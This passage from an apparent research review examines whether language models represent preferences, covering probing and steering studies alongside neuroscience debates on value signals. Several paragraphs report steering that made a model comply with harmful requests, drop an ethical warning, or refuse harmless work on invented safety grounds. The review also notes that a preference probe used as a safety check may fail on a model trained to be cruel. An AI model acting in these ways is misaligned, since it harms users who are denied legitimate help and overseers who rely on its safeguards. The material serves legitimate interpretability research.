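A honeybee swarm choosing a new home is another example. Sites differ in about 20 ways that matter, but each scout checks only three or four, and does it badly. Scouts that find good sites compete to recruit others until one site wins. The number of followers a site has correlates with its quality, but the swarm never adds up the site's merits.

Hayden and Niv also argue that apparent value signals may represent something else. A valuable offer attracts attention, makes an animal move more vigorously and prepares it for a particular action, so the activity of neurons involved in any of these would correlate with value. Some neurons may instead represent which item is on offer. In an early study, neurons responded weakly to an item when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. This looks more like the result of a comparison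 than a value the brain could use as an input to it.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic proposed that people construct preferences only when they have to choose, using whatever options and cues are present. This would explain why different ways of measuring someone's preferences give different results. If people relied on one stored scale, the measures should agree.

Finally, an animal can learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After actor–critic training, the actor's weights for them might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. The agent chooses as well as possible, but its weights don't show that the second action is better than the first, or that the last two are equally good.

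Hayden and Niv cite an experiment on people that fits this account. Participants learnt which of two options brought rewards more often and, separately, which of two others brought punishments less often. When later offered the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones, they tended to choose the punishing one. Participants comparing estimates of value should have chosen the option that sometimes brought a reward, but a learnt tendency would favour the option that had been the better choice in its pair.

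### The neuroeconomists' replies

Camillo Padoa-Schioppa is the best-known defender of the view that the orbitofrontal cortex carries value signals. In monkeys choosing between juices, his laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis has found three groups of cells in this area. One group represents the value of an offer, another which juice the monkey chooses, and a third the value of the chosen juice. He and his colleagues argue that these cells form a decision circuit, since a simulated network of similar cells can make such choices, and random variation in the activity of each group correlates with variation in the monkey's choices.

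Some of this evidence is hard to explain by simple features of the juices. In *Correction*, a note on one of their own papers, McDannald, Esber and colleagues (2014) describe what they consider the most powerful argument. A monkey's choices may imply that a drop of one juice is worth two drops of another, and this ratio varies between sessions and pairs of juices. How steeply neurons responded to one juice relative to the other varied with this ratio. McDannald and colleagues acknowledge that signals for a variety of features could still produce this relationship.

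Interventions provide stronger evidence that the signals matter. When Padoa-Schioppa's team stimulated the region electrically, the monkeys' choices changed, and WashU Medicine reported the team's conclusion that values computed there are a necessary part of choosing. Results from rodents conflict. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, switched off the middle part of the region in rats, which disrupted another task but did not change the rats' choices. Switching off the outer part in an earlier experiment had not changed them either. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, switched off the outer part in mice, which made their choices erratic. The species and tasks differ, so neither result refutes the other.

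O'Doherty (2014), in *The problem with value*, accepts that many supposed value signals are ambiguous, but sees this as a reason to design better experiments. These must show that a response reflects an outcome's value rather than its identity, the information it provides, its effects on the body and on movement, or its tendency to attract attention. Hayden and Niv reply that controlling for all of these can make a task so unnatural that its results are weak evidence about ordinary choices.

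Later studies made some of these distinctions. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* applied stricter statistical tests to recordings from several brain areas and still found value signals, but these were widely spread and mixed with signals for other parts of the decision. *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value* found that some apparent value signals, particularly in sensory areas, might represent features from which the brain later constructs a value. After the researchers accounted for these features, a value signal remained in the medial prefrontal cortex. The evidence therefore favours some representation of value in the brain, but not the view that every choice depends on a single scale.

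### What carries over to neural networks

Some of the neuroscientists' difficulties are practical, and these largely disappear in a network. A researcher can record every activation, run the same input again with one activation changed, and restore the original network afterwards. A dispute like the one over rats and mice would be much easier to resolve if both teams could test the same individual.

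The alternative explanations remain, but researchers can test them more precisely.

| What an apparent utility signal might represent | Example in a language model | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The identity of the outcome | The activation detects animals, which the model usually favours | Make the same animal more or less appealing and see whether the activation changes |
| Attention | The activation detects dramatic events | Compare very good outcomes with very bad ones, which should attract attention equally |
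| An action plan | The activation prepares the answer "A" | Swap the order of the options |
| The result of a comparison | The activation shows which of two outcomes has won | Present one outcome on its own |

The probes in *Utility Engineering* read the activations for one outcome at a time, so they could not simply be detecting a planned answer or the result of a comparison. The first explanation is harder to rule out, because a probe can predict utilities quite well by recognising kinds of outcome.

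Hayden and Niv's argument from direct learning applies even more clearly to networks than to brains. Policy-gradient training does not require the policy network to store what each action is worth. Pretraining does not require this either, since a language model could predict text using many separate rules about what people tend to say. A utility could fit the resulting choices closely without matching any single quantity inside the network.

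The idea of constructed preferences needs some adjustment for language models, which compute their activations afresh for every prompt and so, in one sense, construct every preference when asked. The important question is whether a model computes the same quantity for an outcome each time. Researchers could locate a candidate quantity in forced choices, then test whether it also predicts and drives choices when a neutral answer is available or when the model picks between real tasks. If a different quantity drove choices in each format, the fitted utility would summarize several processes.

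Hayden and Niv also propose a test of whether a signal represents amounts on a common scale. Neurons that represent value should respond the same way to a new combination of two cues, each promising 0.1 ml of juice, as to a single cue promising 0.2 ml. An equivalent test for a language model would compare its activations for saving ten people in each of two towns with those for saving twenty people in one town. A matching response would be hard to explain as recognition of a familiar phrase. But the model might have just added the numbers, so researchers would also need to show that the response differed between twenty people saved and twenty people harmed.

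Full access to a network's internals does not solve what Hayden and Niv call the "neuroeconomic relativity problem". Researchers infer value from choices, so they have no independent measure of value to check whether a signal follows value or only preference. They can partly make up for this by changing the reasons for a choice. For example, they might tell a model that a charity is fraudulent and check whether the activation for a donation falls before the model is offered any choice. But the activation could fall because the model now represents the charity as dishonest, and only further interventions could show whether that representation affects its choices as an evaluation or as a fact.

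## Directions in activation space that track preference

Researchers mostly use probing and steering to look inside a language model for something that matches its fitted utilities. Either method can succeed with a direction that the model does not normally use to make choices.

### What a probe can show

A probe is itself trained, so it may learn a task without much help from the network's activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech labels, so that "dog" might be labelled a preposition wherever it appeared, and trained the probes again. A probe can learn these random labels only by memorising them word by word.

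A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. A more flexible probe, with a hidden layer, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Most searches for preferences use linear probes, which memorise less but can still memorise a lot.

A probe can also find information that the network has but never uses. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes an experiment that removed grammatical information from a language model's activations. Probes had read this information accurately, but removing it did not always make the model much worse at predicting text. In another experiment, researchers trained networks on data in which a property never varied and so could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the networks' activations.

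Recent models also have activations that track a quantity but give little control over the model's output. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found activations in Llama-3.1-70B that tracked the entropy of its output, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Steering these activations across a range of 0.93 units changed the entropy in chats by only 0.04. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites a study of medical triage in which a probe identified hazardous cases almost perfectly, but four kinds of intervention failed to make the model act on that information.

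### What steering can show

Steering is a more direct test, but the direction that best separates two cases is not always the best one to steer with. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied prompts with conflicting instructions and compared several directions in Llama-3.1-8B. The direction that best separated the cases scored 0.156 on the study's measure of steering success, while an average of four probes scored 0.530.

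Even a successful steering result can be hard to interpret, because adding a vector can produce activations that no ordinary prompt would. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that stronger steering made a model lean further towards a target concept, such as praise in a restaurant review, but also made its output less coherent. They suggest that ordinary activations lie in a limited region of the space, and that the later layers process activations outside it unreliably.

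In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), researchers took a model that was predicting numbers from a bell curve centred on 300 and steered it in a straight line towards the activations for a curve centred on 700. Halfway there, the predictions should have centred on 500 with the same spread as before, but they were much more spread out. The activations for the different bell curves lay along a bent path, and the straight line between two of them left that path.

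Steering shows that a direction can change a model's choices, but not that it normally does so. Researchers can come closer to testing normal operation by removing the direction, or by replacing some of the model's activations with ones from another ordinary run, and then checking whether its choices change.

### Several directions can fit equally well

Suppose two activations, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both equal the task's utility for every task in a dataset. Probes with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) then all predict the utilities perfectly, although the first two are at right angles. If the later layers use only $x_1$, steering along (1, 0) changes the model's choices, but steering along (0, 1) does not. Steering along (1, 5) has the same effect as (1, 0), because changing $x_2$ makes no difference.

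Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, generalise the last point. For small changes, the effect of a steering vector $v$ on the logits is about $Jv$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each logit responds to each activation. If some other vector $v_0$ has no effect, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

Steering vectors $v$ and $v + v_0$ produce the same behaviour, so we cannot tell from behaviour alone which one represents the concept. This argument holds near a particular input, but a $v_0$ that has no effect on one prompt may affect another.

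They also compared two ways of finding vectors for traits such as politeness, in two small models. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The pairs of vectors had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, yet their effects never differed by more than 0.27 standard deviations. This may mean that neither vector had much effect, since two vectors that point in nearly opposite directions should push a trait in opposite directions.

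### A preference vector in Gemma and Qwen

Gilg and colleagues provide the most thorough evidence for a preference direction, which they tested in several of these ways. Their 6,000 tasks included real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and harmful requests, and they kept 1,000 for testing. The probe read the residual stream at the token that ends the user's message. Like the probes in *Utility Engineering*, it read one task at a time, so it could not have been detecting a planned answer.

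On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.867 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.943 for Qwen-3.5-122B. To check that the probe was not just recognising kinds of task, Gilg and colleagues left a whole topic out of training and tested the probe on it. The correlations fell only to 0.834 and 0.872.

They also trained a probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that represents the content of a text. This baseline predicted the utilities less well than the probes on Gemma and Qwen. This suggests that the activations of Gemma and Qwen contain more than a description of the task, though a better encoder might narrow the gap.

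*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the same project, also describes a probe trained on Gemma before its chat training, when the model only continued text. This probe predicted the finished chatbot's utilities on new topics with a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.82 for a probe on the chatbot's own activations and 0.35 for one on a simpler text encoder. Much of the information that predicts the chatbot's preferences was therefore present before it learnt to behave as an assistant. The pretrained model may already represent what different characters would like, or it may represent facts about tasks that correlate with being liked.

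The vector also depends on the choice of training tasks. Leaving out the 1,000 tasks from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, rotated it by about 45 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.705 to the original), although the utilities of the remaining tasks hardly changed.

### Changing the preference and keeping the task

Gilg and colleagues added instructions such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" to the prompt to test whether the vector tracks evaluation. The change in the probe's score for tasks about the targeted subjects correlated at about 0.95 with the change in how often the model chose those tasks.

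The instructions nearly state the answer, so the researchers also tried less direct ones. They told the model that it loved cheese and found mathematics tedious, or the reverse, and then measured its response to mathematics problems about cheese. The correlation was 0.88. In another test, they compared two versions of a ten-sentence biography that differed only in whether one sentence expressed enthusiasm for a subject or dislike of it. Of 50 tasks, the one on that subject had the largest increase in score in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. Both versions mentioned the subject, so a probe that only detected mentions would not have produced this result.

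One test used an "evil" persona, a character who enjoys cruelty and is disgusted by constructive work. The researchers paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics. After each request, they inserted a reply that carried it out, and they compared the average scores at the end of the replies.

| Score for harmful requests minus score for harmless ones | Assistant | Evil persona |
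|---|---|---|
| Preference vector in Gemma | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Of the two, only the vector changed sign. A different persona, which claims to have inner experiences but does not enjoy cruelty, reduced the vector's gap without reversing it, so having a persona in the prompt was not enough to cause the reversal. An instruction to lie did reverse the encoder's scores for true and false statements, so the encoder was capable of reversing.

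The result is narrower than the table suggests, because the gap clearly reversed only in Gemma and only at the end of the inserted reply. At the end of the user's message, and at both positions in Qwen, the gap shrank towards zero without crossing it. The gap also shrank by about two-thirds in the encoder, which represents only the text of the conversation, so some of the movement in Gemma could have come from the same descriptive information.

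### Steering a choice between two tasks

Gilg and colleagues then offered Gemma 150 pairs of tasks and used the preference vector to steer it towards one task in each pair and away from the other. At the greatest strength they used, 6% of the average size of the activations, the model chose the favoured task about 99% of the time, compared with about 1% when the signs were reversed. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The preference vector worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other harmless.

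The earlier report found a shift of only about 17 percentage points on pairs where the model was undecided. It used a vector from layer 31, while the later experiment steered at layer 23, where the effect was strongest, which probably explains much of the difference. The researchers chose the final range of strengths after seeing the results. The model's answers stayed coherent within that range, but this doesn't show that its activations were normal.

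The same vector affected more than choices between tasks. When the researchers applied it to every token, Gemma carried out harmful requests 65% of the time, up from 0%. In another test, the prompt asked for help with an email in which a finance director tipped off a friend about a secret takeover. Steering at the tokens that described the tip-off suppressed the ethical warning the model would otherwise have given. Negative steering at the matching tokens of harmless prompts made the model invent ethical problems 49% of the time, compared with 2% when the researchers steered an irrelevant passage.

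Removing the vector had almost no effect on Gemma's choices. The researchers deleted the component along it from the activations at every token and had Gemma choose again. The new choices matched the original ones 98–99% of the time, even when the deletion was at layer 23. Deleting random directions changed more choices, leaving 75–96% the same. Gemma can evidently choose without the vector, perhaps because many other directions carry the same information. But one would expect random directions to matter less than the vector, so their larger effect makes the experiment harder to interpret.

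Gilg and colleagues also showed Gemma the same two tasks in both orders and copied the activations at the end of the message from one run into the other. This reversed the choice in 56.9% of cases. The copying worked in layers 25 to 34, mostly later than the layers where steering worked, which suggests that the model evaluates the tasks first and then stores its choice at the end of the message. However, the copy replaced all the activations at that position, so the result does not show that the preference vector caused the reversals.

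Steering changed the probability of a choice by only 0.06 on Qwen, compared with 0.94 on Gemma, even though the probe predicted Qwen's utilities better than Gemma's. Making the steering up to 40 times stronger did not help. The trial covered only ten pairs of tasks, however, and Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components. Other researchers have found such models hard to steer with a single vector. A better method might work, but there is no good evidence yet that the direction drives Qwen's choices.

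Even in Gemma the direction is not unique. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from the data and trained a new probe on what was left, the new probe predicted utilities on familiar topics almost as well. They could repeat this several times. Only the original direction generalised well to new topics, but the second direction tracked preferences under different personas nearly as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 against 0.58. They therefore claim only that a direction with these properties exists.

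### How far the vector carries over to other personas

The probe was trained on the Assistant's choices, so it might represent only the Assistant's preferences. Gilg and colleagues tested it on six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil character. If the probe always predicted the Assistant's preferences, its correlation with another persona's utilities should be no higher than the correlation between that persona's utilities and the Assistant's.

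The probe's predictions correlated with the actual utilities more strongly than the baseline for all six personas. The correlation was +0.243 even for the evil persona, whose utilities correlate slightly negatively with the Assistant's. Probes trained on each of the seven personas and tested on the other six beat the same baseline in all 42 combinations, with an average correlation of about 0.44. Steering Gemma with the Assistant's vector also moved the probability of choosing the favoured task from about 0.05 to about 0.95 under every persona.

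The seven probes' directions looked quite different, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.09. As the example with two equal activations shows, probes can make similar predictions from very different weights, so low similarity does not rule out a shared representation.

The sharing is partial. A correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. When a probe trained on one non-Assistant persona was applied to another, its predictions correlated at 0.43 with the second persona's utilities but at 0.67 with the first's. The earlier report found a correlation of −0.16 for the same evil character, but it used more tasks and read the activations at a different token, so the result for this persona seems to depend on such details.

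Probes transferred inconsistently to personas trained into the weights. When the researchers trained Qwen to be a sadist, the Assistant's probe scored −0.10 on the sadist's utilities, and a probe trained on the sadist scored +0.05 on the Assistant's. Each probe worked well on its own version of the model, scoring 0.71 for the sadist and 0.94 for the Assistant. In another test, however, a probe trained on the standard Llama-3.1-8B beat the baseline on all 11 fine-tuned characters, including a malicious one.

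A developer who wants a safety check might fit such a probe to a well-behaved assistant and then apply it to a version that training has made cruel. Based on the evidence from Qwen, the probe's scores could be unrelated to what the new version prefers.

### Liking, assent or compliance

A direction that predicts and changes choices between tasks may still represent something other than liking, such as compliance with the persona in the prompt. An obedient model would choose harmful tasks under the evil persona without evaluating them. Gilg and colleagues have good evidence against this explanation. If the vector increased obedience, it should have pushed the evil persona towards harmful tasks wherever they added it. Instead, when they added it to a harmless task, the persona chose that task. They had also trained the probe on the Assistant's choices, without any persona prompt.

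The vector could still represent a more general readiness to go along with something. Adding it made Gemma more willing to carry out harmful requests and made the evil persona talk more cruelly. But strong positive steering sometimes made Gemma refuse ordinary work as beneath it, and strong negative steering made it refuse harmless requests on invented safety grounds. These responses look more like a high and a low opinion of something than like cooperation with the user, although it is not always clear what the opinion is about.

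A more serious rival explanation is that the direction tracks assent instead of preference. The probe was trained only on choices between tasks, but it scored true statements higher than false ones, by an average of about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. When a prompt told Gemma that it was a compulsive liar, the difference reversed to −1.84. The direction could still track preference if the Assistant likes saying true things and the liar likes saying false ones. But it may instead track what the current character would affirm, if characters tend to affirm tasks they are happy to do.

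Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, started from judgments instead of choices between tasks. They asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the model's activations varied most. At the layer they chose, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation, and a statement's position along it correlated at 0.892 with the model's verdict.

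Steering along this direction also changed whether the model classified news headlines as positive or negative. It controlled choices between words with good and bad meanings, such as "correct" and "incorrect", but had no significant effect on choices between neutral words, such as "apple" and "banana". Lu and colleagues named the direction the valence-assent axis because it seemed to represent both what is good and what is true. They found a similar axis in all eight models they studied.

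Their evidence for the second part of the name comes from simple facts about the alphabet, such as whether "a" comes before "b". They found the main direction of variation in this task separately. The positions of the statements along it correlated at 0.995 with their positions along the original axis. This figure makes the two directions sound nearly identical, but it is easy to obtain when the data form two groups. Suppose true statements lie at +1 and false ones at −1 on both axes, with independent random variation of 0.1 on each. The correlation is

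$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.99$$

even though the variation within each group is unrelated. The result is good evidence that an axis found from value judgments also separates true from false statements. It is weaker evidence that goodness and truth share a single representation.

Steering along the axis also changed the model's reasoning. When Lu and colleagues steered against the correct answer, the model often made up facts to support the wrong one, such as claiming that "i" comes before "h" to place "ice" before "house". In smaller models, the axis followed the model's own answers more closely than the correct ones. Both findings are consistent with the axis representing what the model is about to endorse, which may differ from what it wants to be true.

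Researchers could test whether the preference vector tracks liking or assent by comparing true but unwelcome statements, such as a report that a famine has begun, with false but welcome ones. The welcome statements should score higher if the vector tracks liking, and the true ones should score higher if it tracks assent. If it tracks assent, someone who mistook it for a measure of liking would conclude that the model likes bad events whenever it believes they have happened.

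### Emotion concepts and good or bad states

Sofroniew and colleagues derived directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, from stories the model had written about those emotions, according to Gilg and colleagues. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reports that the directions differ mainly in ways that correspond roughly to valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal. Steering the model along these directions changed its preferences and how often it misbehaved.

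This is further evidence that representations of good and bad feelings can influence choice. But the model represented the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's, and the directions for the current speaker overlapped with directions taken from stories about third parties. So the same direction can be active when a model describes someone else's feelings. The effect on choice could come from making one option seem pleasant in the way a scene in a story can seem pleasant.

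Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, addressed one weakness of steering by turning it off before the model made a choice. They derived a valence vector from short passages about states such as serenity and dread. A model then read descriptions of two imaginary zones with meaningless names. The researchers steered it while it processed the text about one zone, stopped steering, and asked it to choose which zone to continue in. The words were the same in every condition, so only the stored results of the earlier computation differed.

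In five of seven models, more positive steering made the model more likely to choose the zone. Random vectors had much smaller effects. Gemma-3-27B was one of the two exceptions, even though the preference vector steered its choices effectively. The two vectors came from different data, and a positive feeling attached to a place need not have the same effect as a positive score attached to a task.

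In one model family, the effect was nearly absent after pretraining and appeared mainly during direct preference optimisation, which suggests that training on preferences links the direction to choice. However, the effect was about as large when the text described another person's visit, and the model also expected a stranger to choose the positively steered zone. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the model seems to represent the induced state as a property of the zone. If so, the model could have acquired something like a belief that the zone is pleasant.

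They also let one model control its own steering. It often removed negative steering, especially when the steering was stronger, but it did not tend to add positive steering. A simple desire for positive states would predict both behaviours. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) found a weaker link between valence and choice in Gemma-2-9B. Adding a valence direction only modestly shifted choices involving described pain and pleasure, and there was little evidence that any single place in the network was necessary for those choices.

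### The preference direction on the six conditions

The evidence for the preference vector is better than for most of the other candidates, but it differs between the two models.

| Condition | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts choice | Yes, including on new topics | Yes, including on new topics |
| Tracks evaluation | Yes for stated likes and dislikes; reverses for harmful tasks at one position only | Yes for stated likes and dislikes; does not reverse for harmful tasks |
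| Drives choice | Can move choices strongly, but removing it barely changes them | No good evidence |
| Is distinct from belief | Unsettled, because it also separates true from false statements | Unsettled for the same reason |
| Concerns ends | Not tested | Not tested |
| Has a stable owner | Changes with the persona, with partial sharing between personas | Almost no transfer to a persona trained into the weights |

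On a motivational account of desire, the result in Gemma is encouraging because the vector can make an indifferent choice nearly certain. The removal experiment calls for caution but does not refute the account, since the same choice may have several internal causes. On an evaluative account, the changes under different instructions and personas matter more, because they bear on whether the vector tracks liking or assent.

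Testing the condition about ends requires a different kind of experiment. The probe was trained on choices between tasks, and a model might choose a task because it values the result, because the task is easy, or because it expects to answer correctly. The vector could predict the choice equally well in each case. Researchers could adapt the devaluation test by telling the model that nobody will use its answer, or that someone has already solved the problem, and checking whether the score falls. If the score stayed high and the model still chose the task, the model might care more about doing the task than about its result, or it might only have a habit of picking tasks of that kind.

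A model may pick tasks it expects to do well, and this possibility is especially hard to exclude because preference and expected success would then rise together. Jiang and colleagues' axis tracks how well an attempt is going once it has begun. Separating preference from expected success would require tasks the model likes but usually fails, and tasks it dislikes but finds easy.

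## Directions that track how well a task is going

A progress bar at 80% shows that a download is nearly complete, but not what the file is or whether anyone wants it. An estimate of success inside a language model would have the same limitation. In symbols, the estimate is

$$S(s) = P(\text{the system reaches } g \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the situation so far, such as a half-finished proof, and $g$ is the goal. The estimate is relative to a goal, but it doesn't show which one. Suppose one chess player is trying to win and another is trying to lose to a small child. If each has a 90% chance of succeeding, $S$ is 0.9 for both.

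The estimate also leaves out how much the system wants the goal. A student might have a 90% chance of finishing a worksheet, which has a utility of 1, and a 30% chance of winning a scholarship, which has a utility of 10. If failing at either has a utility of 0, the expected utilities are 0.9 and 3. The student should work on the scholarship application, though $S$ is higher for the worksheet.

A success direction tracks $S$ in a model's activations. Steering along it should make the model more or less confident in what it is doing without changing what it is trying to do. Other directions can change where an agent is heading. For example, the "top right vector" in Turner's *Maze-solving agents* attracted a maze-solving network to the top right corner of each maze.

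### A guessing game

Jiang and colleagues built their value axis from 300 conversations about a guessing game. The player rewrites a series of paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash or naming a musical instrument. The player gets up to five attempts per paragraph, and the only feedback is +1 or −1 after each attempt. Somewhere between the second and sixth paragraphs, the player works out the rule and gets every later paragraph right on the first attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the player's turns in the style of Qwen3-8B, which let the researchers control when the player discovered the rule. They then ran the conversations through Qwen and recorded its activations.

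The axis is the mean, across all the conversations, of a difference in Qwen's activations within the first paragraph after the discovery. If the rule required a dash, this difference is the average activation over the words after the dash minus the average over the words before it.

On 25 new rules, the axis distinguished words after the successful token from words before it with an AUROC above 0.95. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen word from the first group scores higher than one from the second, so guessing would give 0.5. The words after the token also come later in the paragraph, so a direction that tracked position could do well too. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the axis may include accidental features of the game.

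Their tests on other tasks are better evidence, because position can hardly explain the results. Qwen answered 455 questions from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and the researchers then asked it whether each answer was correct. The reading was higher on "yes" than on "no". When they asked whether the answer was incorrect, the pattern reversed, so the axis does not simply respond to agreement. Readings were also lower in attempts where Qwen backtracked with a phrase such as "Wait", and they dropped sharply just before the phrase.

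On 225 programming problems, the reading was usually higher for a correct solution than for a damaged copy. The difference was largest when the researchers shuffled the lines (Cohen's d of 1.05) or shortened the variable names to single letters (0.69), and smaller when they introduced actual bugs. A program with single-letter names normally still works, so the axis seems to respond partly to whether code looks well written.

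Steering Qwen towards high value made it more likely to say that a half-finished solution would turn out correct, and less likely to backtrack. It also wrote shorter programs with fewer comments. Steering it towards low value made it backtrack more and write long, rambling comments. The direction therefore influences at least one kind of choice, whether to continue with an approach or abandon it.

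### Confidence in a choice already made

Jiang and colleagues then trained 50 versions of Qwen with direct preference optimisation, each to pick a particular word, such as "accordion", from a short list. The models picked their word 27% of the time before training and 88% of the time after. The researchers placed each word on the list in the model's reply in turn and measured the axis each time. The favoured word had the highest reading in 36.2% of trials, up from a near-chance 21% before training.

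This is good evidence that training a preference can change the readings, since the training did not directly target them. But the readings changed much less than the behaviour did. If the models had always picked the word with the highest reading, they would have picked the favoured word in about 36% of trials, but they actually picked it in 88%.

The change also affected unrelated work. Models told to use their favoured word in variable names wrote programs with fewer comments, as they had under positive steering. Models that had learnt to avoid a word wrote longer programs when they had to use it.

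The readings rose only in the model's own reply. In the ten models Jiang and colleagues checked, the favoured word in the user's list had the highest reading in 19.3% of trials before training and 20.2% after. They also steered the original Qwen along the axis at the tokens of one option in the list, before it had chosen. This did not make Qwen pick that option more often. The selection rate was highest, at about 38%, with almost no steering, and fell when they steered further in either direction. They conclude that the axis reflects the model's confidence in its own course rather than how desirable an option is.

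By contrast, in a similar test, adding Gilg and colleagues' preference vector to the tokens of one task made Gemma choose that task about 99% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the models and choices differ, and the preference vector barely changed the choices of a larger Qwen model. Perhaps Qwen's choices are just hard to steer from the prompt.

A second direction from the guessing game makes that explanation less likely. Jiang and colleagues computed a "boundary axis" by subtracting the activations for the paragraph in which the player discovered the rule from those for the next paragraph, which the player wrote after receiving the first +1. Steering an option along this axis raised the rate at which Qwen chose it from 37.7% to 44.1%. The effect is modest, but it shows that steering an option in the prompt can change this model's choice. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the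 axis represents how good something is, in the sense of how likely it is to earn the user's approval.

Readings on the value axis are also easier to explain as confidence than as liking. Jiang and colleagues recorded Qwen's readings at the end of about 57,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Some of the highest came from requests to extract figures from a passage and return them in a fixed format. "Is Taiwan China?" and a request for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake* produced some of the lowest. Qwen may be more confident about the extraction requests because they usually have one right answer, whereas a synopsis can go wrong in many ways.

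### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* looks for estimates of success in individual entries of the residual stream, which it calls neurons. The researchers first train a small network to predict, from all the entries at one layer, whether the model's answer will be correct. They train it with temporal-difference learning, using a final reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

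They then rank the entries by the total size of the weights that connect them to the probe. They remove the lowest-ranked entries from the probe's input and check how well the probe can still predict, before the model has written anything, whether the model will succeed. The predictions stay about as accurate with fewer than 1% of the entries left. The paper calls the highest-ranked entries value neurons.

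The predictions are only moderately accurate, with an average AUROC of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks. Asking the models how confident they were gave 0.52. Question length alone gave 0.62, and it did better than the value neurons for the smallest model. Probes that read the end of a finished answer mostly scored above 0.8 on another mathematics benchmark.

The more striking result came from setting the top 1% of value neurons to zero, one layer at a time, in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model normally solved 75.2% of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics benchmark.

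| Layer | Accuracy without the top 1% of value neurons | Accuracy without a random 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% |

The model's performance clearly depends on these entries, but the experiment does not show that it depends on the estimate of success. A model that had only lost track of how well it was doing might become overconfident or give up early, but it probably would not fail nearly every problem. The entries may also carry other information that the model needs to solve problems.

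To test for general damage, the researchers also removed four other kinds of entry known for unusually large activations or influence. In layer 2, removing the most harmful of these reduced accuracy by 9.4 percentage points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons. This is evidence against some explanations based on general damage, but the researchers acknowledge that large activations could still account for part of the effect. They suggest steering the value neurons next. If raising or lowering the estimate made the model more or less persistent without damaging its reasoning, that would be much better evidence that the model uses the estimate.

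The paper's "dopamine neurons" track surprise. The first version selected entries whose activity dipped when the model failed despite a high predicted chance of success, and peaked when it succeeded despite a low one. A later version trained a second probe to predict how much the chance of success changes from one paragraph to the next. One entry in layer 5 peaked when the model found a key step in a problem and dipped when it made a mistake.

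The signal is noisier than such examples suggest. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the average rank correlation between predicted and measured surprises was 0.28 at the best setting. The signal is still useful, because using this probe to choose each next paragraph from four candidates raised average accuracy on MATH500 to 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random.

### Whether the brain vocabulary fits

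In neuroscience, "value" often means what something is worth to the animal. *Dopamine neurons code internal subjective reward value in BDM auction-like mechanism* describes experiments from Wolfram Schultz's laboratory in which monkeys bid part of a supply of water for a reward. Their dopamine responses varied with their bids, and so with how much water they would give up. The training target for the model's value neurons, by contrast, is an answer key, and the experiments on the model don't measure what it would give up to be right.

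Many value signals in the brain also distinguish between the available options. *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex* reports neurons in monkeys that encoded the estimated values of choices. In one area, the estimates for the options flipped when a choice led to an unusual outcome. The value neurons in language models instead estimate the value of the current situation as a whole, as the value head at the junction did.

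The word "dopamine" suggests a role in learning. *Phasic Dopamine Drives Conditioned Responding Beyond Its Role in Learning* (Hennig, Burrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a prominent hypothesis that dopamine neurons signal the prediction errors the brain uses to update its estimates of value. A finished language model's weights do not change, so its dopamine neurons cannot cause learning that outlasts the conversation, though they might still help revise the value estimate within one answer. When the researchers removed the model's value neurons, the activity of a dopamine neuron changed. This experiment did not test whether dopamine neurons influence value neurons, as learning would require.

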